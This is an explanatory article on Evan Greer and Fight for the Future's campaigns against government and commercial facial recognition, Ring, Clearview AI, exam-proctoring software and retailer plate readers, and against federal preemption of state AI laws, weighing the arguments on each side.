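# Evan Greer's campaigns on AI surveillance and AI regulation

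## Evan Greer, Fight for the Future and the campaign to ban government facial recognition

Evan Greer is an American musician and activist who directs Fight for the Future, a US digital-rights group. Since 2019 she has campaigned for a ban on government use of facial recognition, software that identifies people or confirms their identity by turning an image of a face into numbers and comparing them with those of stored faces. She has also campaigned on commercial surveillance products, federal attempts to override state AI laws, and how Congress should regulate AI.

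Before she campaigned against facial recognition, Greer toured internationally as a singer-songwriter, sharing stages with Pete Seeger and Billy Bragg. She had also been an activist around Boston since high school, according to Personal Democracy's *Evan Greer*, a short biography from her years as Fight for the Future's campaign director. At Fight for the Future she became known for organising on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. When federal regulators moved to drop the rules in 2017, she predicted that much of the fight would shift to Congress, according to *Meet the Woman Leading the Fight to Save Net Neutrality*, the Benton Institute's summary of an interview with her. The Senate voted to restore the rules in May 2018, and VICE called Greer and Fight for the Future instrumental in that vote, but the House never voted to do so.

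By July 2019 Greer was deputy director of Fight for the Future. She still held that post in April 2021, when Common Dreams (2021) quoted her, and was director by the middle of that year. The group's *Staff* page lists her duties as strategy and messaging for all the campaigns, dealing with legislators and the press, and crisis response. Sarah Roth-Gaudette holds the separate post of executive director.

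Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded Fight for the Future in 2011, and it became known the following January for website blackouts against two copyright bills. In a typical campaign, the staff build a website around a single demand, often named after it, with a form visitors can use to write to their lawmakers. The group follows up with petitions and coalition letters, and sometimes works with musicians. The guitarist Tom Morello, for example, worked with Greer to keep facial recognition out of music festivals. Most figures for how many people the campaigns reach come from the group itself.

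### How the software searches a crowd

Facial recognition can confirm one person's identity, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's before unlocking, or it can search for a match among many people. The campaign is mainly about searching. A camera captures a face, and the software converts it into a string of numbers and compares that string with the strings for everyone on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and any score above a threshold set by the operator triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer wanted people but makes more false matches, in which it treats two different people as the same person.

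When very few people in a crowd are on a watchlist, even a small error rate can make most facial recognition alerts wrong. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 passers-by, five of whom are on a watchlist. The software finds all five, but it also wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, or about 50 people. Police receive about 55 alerts, and about 50 of them (91%) point to the wrong person, even though the software was right about 99.9% of the people it scanned.

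Biometric Update's *U.S. advocacy group launches campaign for national ban on government facial recognition* reported that Greer's group drew on a count from London's Metropolitan Police, who had confirmed only 2 of 104 alerts as correct. On its campaign website, the group used this count to claim that the technology identifies the wrong person up to 98% of the time. The claim is a fair description of the alerts, but it would badly mislead readers who took it to mean that the software fails on 98% of the faces it scans, as plenty probably would.

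### The federal campaign, 2019 to 2026

Fight for the Future launched BanFacialRecognition.com on 9 July 2019. Fight for the Future (2019) described itself as the first national organisation to call for a complete federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Days earlier, the press had revealed that the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were searching state driver's licence photos without the drivers' consent. Gizmodo reported that ICE's searches had included bystanders and witnesses. San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already banned their own agencies from using the technology. "We don't need to regulate it, we need to ban it entirely," Greer said, comparing the moment to a chance to go back and stop governments from ever building nuclear or biological weapons.

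That September more than 30 organisations joined the campaign, and its website became a shared hub with a map of where agencies used the technology and where people were trying to stop them. Fight for the Future's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use* (2019) lists Greenpeace USA, MoveOn and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among them. The group said the organisations came from across the political spectrum and had 15 million members between them, though most were progressive or civil-rights organisations. Some allies raised more immediate concerns than Greer, who had compared the technology with weapons. Tawana Petty of the Detroit Community Technology Project spoke about Project Green Light, a surveillance programme already running in her city. Adrian Reyna of United We Dream, an immigrant-rights group, expected more immigration raids.

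In December 2019 the coalition took more than 75,000 petitions to Congress, planning to deliver them before a House Oversight Committee hearing that was then postponed. Greer, in Fight for the Future's *Groups Deliver More Than 75,000 Petitions Calling for Congress to Stop Stalling* (2019), called this the largest display of public opinion on the issue. The signers had already chosen a side, however, so the total is better evidence of the campaign's organisation than of public opinion. The campaigners also visited Senators Chris Coons and Mike Lee, whose own bill would have required a court order for prolonged tracking of a person. Greer said the bill would do nothing about the surveillance already under way and that its loopholes would authorise abusive uses. She asked the two senators to rewrite it.

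On 25 June 2020, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, all Democrats, introduced the bill Greer wanted, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would bar federal agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition or similar systems, or information from them, until Congress passed a law authorising a specific use. Congress cannot order a city's police to do the same, so the bill would also withhold certain federal law-enforcement grants from states and cities that did not adopt a substantially similar ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020), people injured by a violation could sue, and the federal government could not use the resulting information as evidence.

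Greer gave the bill her group's full endorsement. In the same statement, which appears in Fight for the Future's *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), she said that the technology "cannot be reformed or regulated" and that lawmakers should abolish it. The bill did not quite fit that position, because it left open a slow route to regulation. Congress could bring facial recognition back through a law that named the authorised agency and set auditing requirements. The 2021 version also made minimum accuracy standards a condition of lifting the halt, according to Reason (2021). The bill did offer abolitionists a change in the default, since the halt would last until Congress voted to undo it.

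Congress never reached that choice. The 2020 bill never left the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its sponsors tried again in June 2021, and LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) lists that version as dead after referral to the same committee. They introduced another in March 2023, and Gizmodo (2023) wrote that such bills appear often and soon vanish. Caitlin Seeley George, Fight for the Future's campaigns and managing director, spoke for the group this time. In *Massive coalition throws weight behind reintroduced facial recognition ban bill* (2023), she cited further wrongful arrests of Black men and new use of the technology by the tax and airport security agencies.

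One reason for the failures is that no version of the bill has a named Republican sponsor. In 2019 the group was encouraged that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Jim Jordan, who agree on very little, were both alarmed about facial recognition. In 2020 Greer warned that Republicans who talked about civil liberties would look like hypocrites if they did not back the bill.

A narrower bill came in February 2026, after ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agents had begun scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app. The US Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* would forbid immigration officers, including local police deputised for immigration work, to possess or use a facial recognition system or to use information from anyone else's system. They would have 30 days to delete what they had already collected. The bill would not restrict the rest of the government, but it is stricter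 than the moratorium in one respect, because it sets no terms under which the officers could use the technology again. Lia Holland, Fight for the Future's campaigns and communications director, rather than Greer, wrote the group's endorsement, *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026). Holland called banning ICE from using facial recognition "a great start" and asked for bans on local government and businesses too.

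In late September 2026, Markey, Merkley, Jayapal and their allies reintroduced the broad moratorium. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the new version keeps both measures and, as before, only a later act of Congress could lift the federal halt.

As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of these bills, nor the regulatory alternative, and no comprehensive federal law governs facial recognition. Federal agencies follow their own differing rules, and any other rules come from state and city laws, which vary by place. Fifteen states limit or ban some police uses, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*.

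### When it errs and when it works

Greer tends to make two arguments against facial recognition together, as in December 2019, when she called it "dangerous when it works and when it doesn't". The arguments need to be considered separately because better software answers only the second.

One argument for a ban is that facial recognition misidentifies people. Robert Williams, a Black man, told the *Washington Post* in June 2020 how Detroit police had arrested him in front of his family after a false match. In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests the software, published a study of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The sponsors of the September 2026 bill still cite the upper end of that range, a seven-year-old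 figure for the worst algorithms. The same study found that a few of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no gap when they searched a database.

Overall accuracy was improving fast even then. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of database searches, down from 4% in 2014, and developers have kept improving them since. Those tests mostly used good-quality photographs, which are easier to match than frames from a street camera. Still, the trend is clear, and a campaign based only on errors would have a weaker argument every year. In the invented crowd of 50,000, cutting the false-match rate to a tenth of its original level would give police five wrong alerts alongside the five right ones. Cutting it to a hundredth would give them about one wrong alert for every ten right ones.

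Greer's second argument is that facial recognition would do harm even if it were accurate. In Fight for the Future's *Congress needs to stop messing around and ban facial recognition* (February 2020), she said that "even if biased algorithms improve," face scanning would automate existing discrimination and make it worse. The reasoning is that the software gives police more power, and police who already watch some neighbourhoods or protests more closely than others will use it there. A lower error rate would then harm demonstrators by making it easier for an agent to identify them from photographs. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital-rights group, likewise says in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Pramila Jayapal's office, that government face surveillance would be harmful even at 100% accuracy.

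This is the argument that still applies if the software improves, but it depends on showing that governments will misuse the power and that rules will not stop them.

### The "industry trap"

When the campaign began, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all asking Congress to regulate facial recognition, requests that Greer called an "industry trap" (Common Dreams, 2019). In a BuzzFeed News op-ed that month, extracted in Kalbag (*Don’t Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It*), she argued that the companies saw money in selling the technology to governments, airlines and other businesses. In her view, light rules would calm the public and make buyers see a purchase as legal and respectable, so the technology would spread faster than with no law at all, and police would already have it before anyone asked whether they should.

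The motive is easy to believe but proves little, because a company can ask for a good rule for selfish reasons. The claim about speed matters more, but it is a forecast that nobody has been able to check at the federal level, since Congress passed neither a ban nor the light rules. Federal agencies kept adopting facial recognition with no law in place, which is awkward for both sides, and holding out for a ban did not keep it off ICE agents' phones. Legis1 (2026), summarising a Congressional Research Service report from May, described agencies as deploying the technology faster than any regulatory framework could follow.

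Fight for the Future, Greer's group, supports partial bans on facial recognition but opposes laws that would permit its use. In February 2020 it backed a bill to ban the technology in public housing while opposing an industry-friendly "regulatory framework".

### The case for regulated police use

Defenders of police facial recognition argue that a ban would make some crimes harder to solve. Even the US Commission on Civil Rights, which warned of serious risks to minorities, acknowledged that the technology can help identify trafficking victims, according to Biometric Update's *Congressional hearing reveals deep concerns about federal surveillance practices*. Police can treat a match as a lead that a detective must confirm by other means, rather than as proof. Without the software, detectives rely on eyewitnesses, who also misidentify strangers. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think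 tank, argued in response to the 2020 protests that a city that abolishes its police department doesn't need a ban, because nobody would be left to use the software. Cities that keep their police still have to decide how officers may use it.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill of July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 4695* (2025), is the fullest response in Congress to Greer's arguments. It would require police to log their searches, report on them, submit to audits, test for accuracy and bias, and give notice. Like the moratorium, it would withhold funds for noncompliance. Accuracy testing addresses Greer's first argument, about false matches, and the logs partly address her second, because they can expose an officer who looked up demonstrators even when the software identified them correctly.

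Bans also pose a drafting problem. Greene-Sanders (2026), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, advised Congress to define terms carefully, because a loose definition could cover a person unlocking a phone. Bans can also be short-lived. Virginia passed one of the strictest in 2021, but its lawmakers soon voted to lift it. The Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don’t ban it* cited this as a sign that prohibition and unrestricted use are not the only options.

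Greer replies that "no amount of regulation can fix the dangers" of a technology like this. She allows that it may have benefits but says the dangers far outweigh them. As stated, this is more a conviction than an argument, and it is a stronger claim than she needs. She only has to show that agencies will not keep the rules they are likely to get, not that no conceivable rule could work. She has some evidence for that. Her campaign's website pointed out that American police routinely misuse confidential databases to spy on former partners, neighbours and journalists, even though rules already forbid it. Federal agencies have also been slow to take even basic administrative steps. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to track its employees' use of outside facial recognition systems and then assess the risks. As of March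 2026, the bureau had not done the assessment (GAO 2021).

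## Campaigns against Amazon, Clearview AI and exam-monitoring software

While the federal ban bills stalled, Greer's group also pressured the companies that sell surveillance products and the institutions that buy them. A company can change a product within weeks and without a vote, but it can also reverse the change, as Amazon did with its doorbells.

### Amazon's Ring doorbells

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbell cameras that record whoever comes to the door and often part of the street. Police departments that partnered with Ring could ask for recordings through its Neighbors app. An officer picked an area and a time, Ring forwarded the request to camera owners there, and each owner could share footage or refuse. Police needed no warrant because owners gave up the footage voluntarily, but the neighbours and passers-by who appeared in it had no say. According to Fight for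 the Future (2019), departments in exchange promoted Ring's cameras to residents and sometimes subsidised them with public money. WBUR (2025) reported that partner departments could also see maps of active cameras until 2019.

In July 2019 the news site Motherboard revealed that at least 200 agencies had such agreements. Fight for the Future (2019) responded with a campaign asking mayors and city officials to stop their police from making them. The campaign may have had some effect in particular cities, but it did not visibly slow the programme nationally. Ring counted 405 agencies in August 2019, according to Kelleher's *Amazon's Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* (2019). Greer put the number at over 700 in an interview with McCurdy (2020), and a later petition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation put it at more than 1,300.

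Ring made its first concession in June 2021, when it stopped letting police send owners private requests and required officers to post them publicly in the app. It also limited the area and number of requests and restricted those about lawful protests. Fight for the Future's *Widespread Backlash Forces Amazon Ring to Scale Back Police Surveillance Partnerships* (2021) credited a campaign "led by Fight for the Future", along with an outcry from civil-rights organisations. Greer called Ring "inherently incompatible with basic human rights", which suggests no change to the request rules would have satisfied her.

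In January 2024 Ring dropped the request tool (Hadero, 2024, *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage*). Consumer Reports noted that police could still knock on doors or serve Ring with a search warrant. In a statement published by MediaJustice, Greer warned that people could not rely on Amazon to protect their data. She wanted lawmakers to ban such partnerships with police and strictly limit where homeowners and businesses may place cameras. The limits on cameras would reach much further than the ban, since they would apply even to people who never share a recording.

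Her warning about Amazon proved right within eighteen months. Jacobs reports in *Ring reverses course, lets police request video footage again* that in July 2025 Ring began letting police ask for footage again, this time through Axon, the maker of Tasers. Ring also announced a partnership with Flock Safety, whose cameras read vehicle licence plates. It cancelled the partnership in February 2026, days after a Super Bowl advertisement for a Ring feature that searches neighbourhood cameras for lost dogs caused an uproar. The companies cited the time and resources that the work would take, and Flock told Fortune (2026) that the cancellation had nothing to do with the advertisement. Given the timing, the uproar probably played a part. In *Notorious Surveillance Company Amazon Cancels Ring-Flock Partnership* (2026), Leila Nashashibi, a campaigner at Greer's group, Fight for the Future, credited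 the momentum of communities and civil society. The group added that Ring was keeping its arrangement with Axon.

Since September 2026 Ring has been introducing encryption that will become the default for all customers, a change that may matter more than any of the earlier ones. Owners keep the key to their recordings, and Ring deletes its own copy after 24 hours, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. After that, police cannot get readable video by serving a warrant on Ring, although they can still ask the owner. Fight for the Future called this "absolutely a victory" in *Ring = ICE*, a page in the organisation's name rather than Greer's, but still asked for end-to-end encryption by default, under which Ring would never hold a usable key. Ring has also added facial recognition that can identify visitors for the owner. A lawsuit from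 June 2026 alleges that Ring collects visitors' biometric data without their consent, according to Hale (2026) in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*.

Greer's group, Fight for the Future, shares the credit for Ring's concessions with many others. Mozilla, which had made the same demands for years, listed the group as an ally along with Color of Change, EFF and the Athena Coalition, and Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed to his years of oversight. Together they repeatedly embarrassed Amazon over police requests but did not end the requests.

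### Rekognition and the Washington demonstration

Amazon also sold facial recognition to police. Rekognition, a cloud image-analysis service launched in 2016, can compare a face with a collection of photographs that the customer has uploaded. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, uploaded about 300,000 booking photographs and could then search them for a few dollars a month. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and the software produced false matches for 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default similarity threshold of 80% instead of the much higher one it recommended to police. This was a fair criticism of the test, but the product did not require police departments to raise the threshold.

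On 14 November 2019 Greer's group used Rekognition to scan passers-by on Capitol Hill. Three activists in white overalls walked around with phones strapped to their heads, and the software compared the faces they scanned with a database of politicians, journalists and lobbyists. By the group's count, they scanned nearly 14,000 faces and matched one congressman, seven journalists and 25 lobbyists. The software also returned a match for the singer Roy Orbison, who died in 1988.

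The demonstration revealed little about the software's accuracy. The activists did not establish who most of the passers-by were, so nobody can calculate how many matches were false or how many people the software missed, and the Orbison match is only an anecdote. The demonstration was much better at showing how accessible face searches were. A small advocacy group had bought them from a public website and used them on strangers near the Capitol, and no federal law prohibited this.

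In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition. Greer dismissed the pause as a public relations stunt. Amazon extended it indefinitely in May 2021, which suggests it was more than a stunt, but the pause is still a company policy with exceptions, and Amazon can end it at any time. In January 2024, it emerged that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause was still in effect and that the service has many uses besides comparing faces.

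The timing suggests that the 2020 protests did more to bring about the pause than any one organisation. IBM had left the facial recognition business two days earlier, and Microsoft announced limits on police sales the day after. The Capitol Hill scan was a small part of the pressure on Amazon. Researchers had been publishing evidence of racial bias for two years, and a shareholder proposal about the human-rights risks of Amazon's facial recognition won more than 40% of the independent vote in 2020, according to the shareholder group Open MIC.

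### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, supplies the photographs that its customers search, whereas Rekognition's customers had to supply their own. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill revealed in the *New York Times* that Clearview had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites. The company has since advertised a collection of tens of billions. Its software saves photographs from public web pages along with each page's address, and indexes the faces so that it can find similar ones quickly. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back photographs of similar faces, with links to where they appeared, which often lead to a name.

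This process has no step at which people give consent. The people in the photographs never opened an account with Clearview, and many did not post the pictures themselves. Making a profile private later does not remove the company's existing copy. To opt out, a person has to know that Clearview exists and, in the United States, usually has to live in a state whose law gives them that right. They must then send the company a photograph of their face so that it can find the others. The company has to continue recognising their face to exclude them from future results.

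Greer does not think better consent forms would fix the harms of any private use of facial recognition. In Fight for the Future's *First-of-its-Kind Letter Calls for Ban on Private and Corporate Use* (2021), she said that "opt-in consent based regulatory frameworks will not address these harms". Her campaign against Clearview would also need a ban on government use, like the one in the federal moratorium bill, because police are the company's main customers.

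The main limits on Clearview so far have come from Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting a faceprint and lets people sue companies that do not. The ACLU and several Illinois groups sued Clearview in 2020. Under the May 2022 settlement, Clearview may not give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the country access to its database. It also agreed to refuse all customers in Illinois, including the police, until 2027. Police elsewhere and federal agencies can still buy the service, and ICE signed a new $3.75 million contract in September 2025.

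In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. The company could not afford to pay the class, so the settlement gave class members a claim to 23% of the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. The members, whose photographs Clearview had collected, will receive more if the company prospers. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal did nothing to stop the collection of photographs. European regulators have fined Clearview tens of millions of euros and ordered it to delete data, but the company denies that they have authority over it.

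Fight for the Future was not a party to the ACLU's case and can claim little credit for the result. The case also complicates Greer's position, because a consent law of the kind she considers inadequate restrained Clearview more than any ban has.

### Remote proctoring software

When universities closed in 2020, many moved exams online and bought remote proctoring software from companies such as Proctorio, ProctorU, Respondus and ExamSoft. A typical product checks the student's identity card, may ask for a sweep of the room with the camera, and then records the webcam, microphone and screen. It flags a missing face, a second face, a voice, a long look away from the screen or unusual typing. Any of these could mean that the student has notes, a phone or a helper, but honest students also look away and live with noisy families. Most products pass the flags to an instructor, sometimes with a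 score that ranks the student's behaviour against that of classmates.

Greer's group asked universities to drop exam-monitoring software and urged the textbook publisher McGraw Hill to end its partnership with Proctorio. It objected that face detection works worse on dark skin, that the software treats some disabilities as suspicious, and that students should not have to let a company film their bedrooms to get a degree. A student who has a tic or needs frequent toilet breaks can behave normally for them and still look unlike the rest of the class. A federal court in Ohio partly agreed about room scans, ruling in August 2022 that Cleveland State University, a public institution, had violated a student's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by scanning his bedroom before a test.

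There is decent evidence that the software made mistakes. In 2021 the student researcher Lucy Satheesan tested the face-detection models she had found in Proctorio's code. They failed to find a face in 57% of images of Black people and 40% of images of white people. Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that Respondus's software flagged University of Louisville students with darker skin more often, with no sign that they had cheated more. In the October 2020 California bar exam, ExamSoft's system flagged about a third of the candidates, and the State Bar cleared most of those flagged. In response to one formal complaint, the Dutch human-rights institute at first suspected that a university's software had discriminated against a Black student, but in 2023 it found that the university had disproved this.

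Such mistakes might be tolerable if the software caught cheats. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Laura Bergmans and colleagues (2021) had 30 volunteers sit an exam under Proctorio and told six of them to cheat, and the software flagged none of the six. The sample was tiny, and all these tests are at least four years old, so they are weak evidence about current products. A camera can also deter cheating without detecting it. Seife Dendir and R. Stockton Maxwell (2020) found that average scores in two online courses fell once the exams were proctored, as one would expect if some students had been cheating before.

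Vendors of exam-monitoring software argue that online cheating is common and that unwatched exams are unfair to students who don't cheat. Philip Newton and Keioni Essex (2023) pooled surveys of students and found that about 45% admitted to cheating online. The vendors also say that their software only flags sessions for a person to review. ProctorU undermined that claim in May 2021, when it stopped selling proctoring that relied on software alone after finding that university staff reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions.

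The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced in early 2021 that it would stop using Proctorio, citing accessibility, and the University of British Columbia restricted automated proctoring that March. Students at both universities had protested, and they deserve more credit for those decisions than Greer's national group, Fight for the Future. Proctorio evidently took the group seriously, though. In a legal dispute with Erik Johnson, a student who had criticised its software, Proctorio subpoenaed Fight for the Future for its communications about the company.

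### Pledges from festivals and campuses

Institutions that had not yet bought facial recognition gave way more easily. In 2019 more than 40 music festivals, including Bonnaroo and Austin City Limits, told the group that they would not use it. *Is your school using facial recognition technology on campus?*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, called that campaign "largely successful". In January 2020 the group and Students for Sensible Drug Policy began asking universities whether they would use the technology, starting with 40 large ones. Dozens answered that they did not use it. The University of California, Los Angeles, which had been considering it, dropped the idea after the group ran about 400 photographs of the university's athletes and staff through Rekognition and reported 58 false matches with mugshots. No festival or university appears to have been caught breaking its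 word since, but that is weak reassurance, because many of the answers only described current plans and the group had no right to inspect cameras. The pledges also did not bind the rest of the entertainment business, and in 2022 Madison Square Garden used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

### The case for banning private use

In an April 2021 letter, more than 20 organisations tried to replace such promises with law. They asked lawmakers and corporate leaders to ban private use of facial recognition, following Portland, Oregon, then the only city with such a ban. The coalition argued that companies already exploit personal data for profit and that nobody should trust them with faces too.

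Greer argued that employees who must accept constant face scanning to have a job are not giving "meaningful consent", and neither are patients who must give biometric data to receive care. She said the same of customers who scan their faces to buy a burrito, arguing that most people do not know the risks.

The employee example is convincing because an employer can comply with a consent law by collecting a signed form from every worker, without giving them any more choice than before. Illinois's law worked against Clearview because the company had never asked anyone for consent. It would do much less against a warehouse that asks everyone and hires only those who agree. A ban is harder to justify in the burrito example, since a customer who can pay with cash has a real alternative. Ignorance of the risks could be an argument for clearer warnings, or for requiring shops to always offer another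 way to pay.

### Lowe's, Home Depot and licence plates

The group took the letter's demand to retailers that summer. Fight for the Future (2021) said that, in response to its campaign, Walmart and Kroger committed not to use facial recognition and Home Depot confirmed that it did not use it. The group listed Lowe's as a user. In 2025, however, a customer sued Home Depot in Illinois, alleging that its self-checkout machines were scanning faces.

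By 2026 the group's main complaint about both hardware chains had become the Flock cameras in their car parks, which photograph passing vehicles and put the images into a searchable database that shows where a car was and when. 404 Media's *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* reported that police can access hundreds of these cameras, citing records that EFF obtained from a Texas sheriff's office. The coalition letter to Lowe's, which Fight for the Future published, accuses the company of giving police footage without a court order whenever they say it concerns a genuine investigation. It demands that Lowe's end all its contracts with Flock.

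Protests outside Lowe's shops followed in August 2026. In September, 56 online creators with a combined 46 million followers told Home Depot and Lowe's that they could not "in good conscience" send people to their shops until they dropped Flock. Many of the creators make home-improvement videos, so the threat had some commercial weight. Flock replied that it has no contract with ICE and that ICE has no direct access to its cameras or customer data, according to Tech Times' *Influencers With 46M Followers Want Home Depot, Lowe's to Drop Flock* (2026). This reply does not address the immigration searches made through local police accounts, which the campaign also cites.

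Greer's colleague Reem Suleiman, rather than Greer, has been the campaign's public voice. Not all her allies want the same thing. Mark Spencer Williams, who runs a local group in North Carolina, said in Fight for the Future's *Lowe’s Home Improvement gets shunned in home state* (2026) that Lowe's has every right to put a camera on its own property. He objects to police getting the data without a warrant. Requiring a warrant would meet his objection and let shops keep the cameras, which benefit them mainly by providing evidence about thefts.

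Neither chain has given in. Shareholders at both companies asked for reports on the privacy risks of sharing the data, and The American Prospect (2026) read the boards' responses as an effort to hide how, or whether, the companies protect customers. In November 2026, Fight for the Future's *New Scorecard* (2026) found plate readers at nine of the ten retailers it surveyed, including Lowe's, Home Depot, Walmart and Kroger. Walmart's and Kroger's 2021 promises covered only facial recognition, so using plate readers did not break them. The ban on private use that Greer asked for that year would not have stopped the plate readers either.

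## Opposition to federal override of state AI laws

Greer's side has won legal limits on facial recognition in states and cities rather than in Congress. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local law, could therefore undo many of them. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. Fight for the Future has opposed preemption throughout, but mostly through Greer's colleagues and coalition letters.

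### The 2025 state AI law moratorium

The first attempt was a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025. The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget.

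Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around that rule by making the moratorium on state AI laws a condition of broadband funding. His first version would have denied states that kept enforcing their AI laws access to a $42 billion programme for extending internet service. He later limited the penalty to $500 million in new money, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, though Democrats said the wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk. A state would find it much harder to refuse a share of $42 billion than a share of $500 million, which it might well give up to keep its laws. Cruz also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

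Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI imitation. On 30 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws protecting children and artists, among others. The exemptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, said states arguably still could not enforce laws like Tennessee's, and Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, called the exemptions "meaningless".

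Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that Blackburn co-sponsored the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation backed Cantwell's side, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The margin makes the Senate look more hostile to preemption than it was. Blackburn had been ready to accept a five-year version the day before, and within a year she was negotiating a three-year one.

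### What Fight for the Future said, and who said it

Just before the vote, Fight for the Future emailed its supporters to ask them to phone their senators. The email came from "Alex at Fight for the Future", not from Greer. Alex wrote that algorithms increasingly decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or an approved insurance claim. Alex argued that Congress was "too broken and slow-moving" to respond, while states such as Colorado and California had started to. According to Alex, the state AI law moratorium would block protections against discrimination in housing, employment and health care without offering a federal alternative, and "could erase years of hard work" on laws restricting technology like facial recognition.

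The point about alternatives was the strongest, because the House text contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Alex also told supporters that states which regulated AI would lose broadband funding for rural and low-income communities. That claim was weaker, because Cruz had already narrowed the penalty and the parties disagreed about how much money was still at stake.

The group also signed all four coalition letters that consumer, labour and civil-rights organisations sent in 2025. The first went to House leaders on 19 May with about 140 signatories and appears in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). In the second, sent to the Senate on 25 June and published by Demand Progress (2025), the signatories called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and said they would accept no version of the moratorium. They repeated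 this to President Trump on 23 July, in a letter also published by Demand Progress, after reports that his AI Action Plan would include preemption. The fourth letter, sent in November, concerned the annual defence bill.

Greer seems to have said little or nothing in public about preempting AI laws, at least outside social media. Her clearest statement on preemption dates from September 2019 and concerns privacy. The Internet Association, then a trade group for large internet companies, had started a campaign for a federal privacy law. Greer said in Fight for the Future's *Silicon Valley launches new campaign against real data privacy legislation* (2019) that the companies wanted Congress to pass a law that let them keep "harvesting and abusing our sensitive data" and struck down California's stronger one. She asked for federal protections that would let people sue and would not "pre-empt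 state laws". Her colleagues argued for the same position on AI in 2025 and 2026, and nothing suggests that she disagrees.

### Would facial recognition laws have fallen?

For the claim about facial recognition, Alex cited a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that also signed the May and June letters. The House text gives the claim some support, because it defined an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Software that scores how closely two faces match, and alerts a police officer or a shop guard, easily fits that definition, so a law restricting facial recognition by name would have survived only under an exemption.

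Only the House version exempted provisions whose violation carried a criminal penalty. Another exemption covered general laws, which treat AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job. Illinois could have argued that its biometric privacy law qualified because it covers faceprints and fingerprints, whatever software a company uses to collect them. Rules written around the technology itself would have been harder to defend. By the summer of 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data, according to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*.

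The House text also joined the several conditions for exempting general laws with "and". Read literally, it exempted a civil law only if the law treated AI equally and had the main purpose of helping people adopt it, which no privacy law does. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, treated the conditions as separate exemptions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* and expected general privacy laws to stand. Courts might have agreed, since judges often read unclear federal laws in the states' favour, but a company sued under a privacy law could still have cited the literal text in its defence.

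Bans on police use were probably safer. MultiState listed laws regulating facial recognition among those likely to be overridden, but laws on state agencies' own use of AI among those likely to survive. A city's ban on police use of facial recognition fits both categories. A city can stop buying software without enforcing a law against anyone, though residents might have lost the chance to sue if the police broke the ban.

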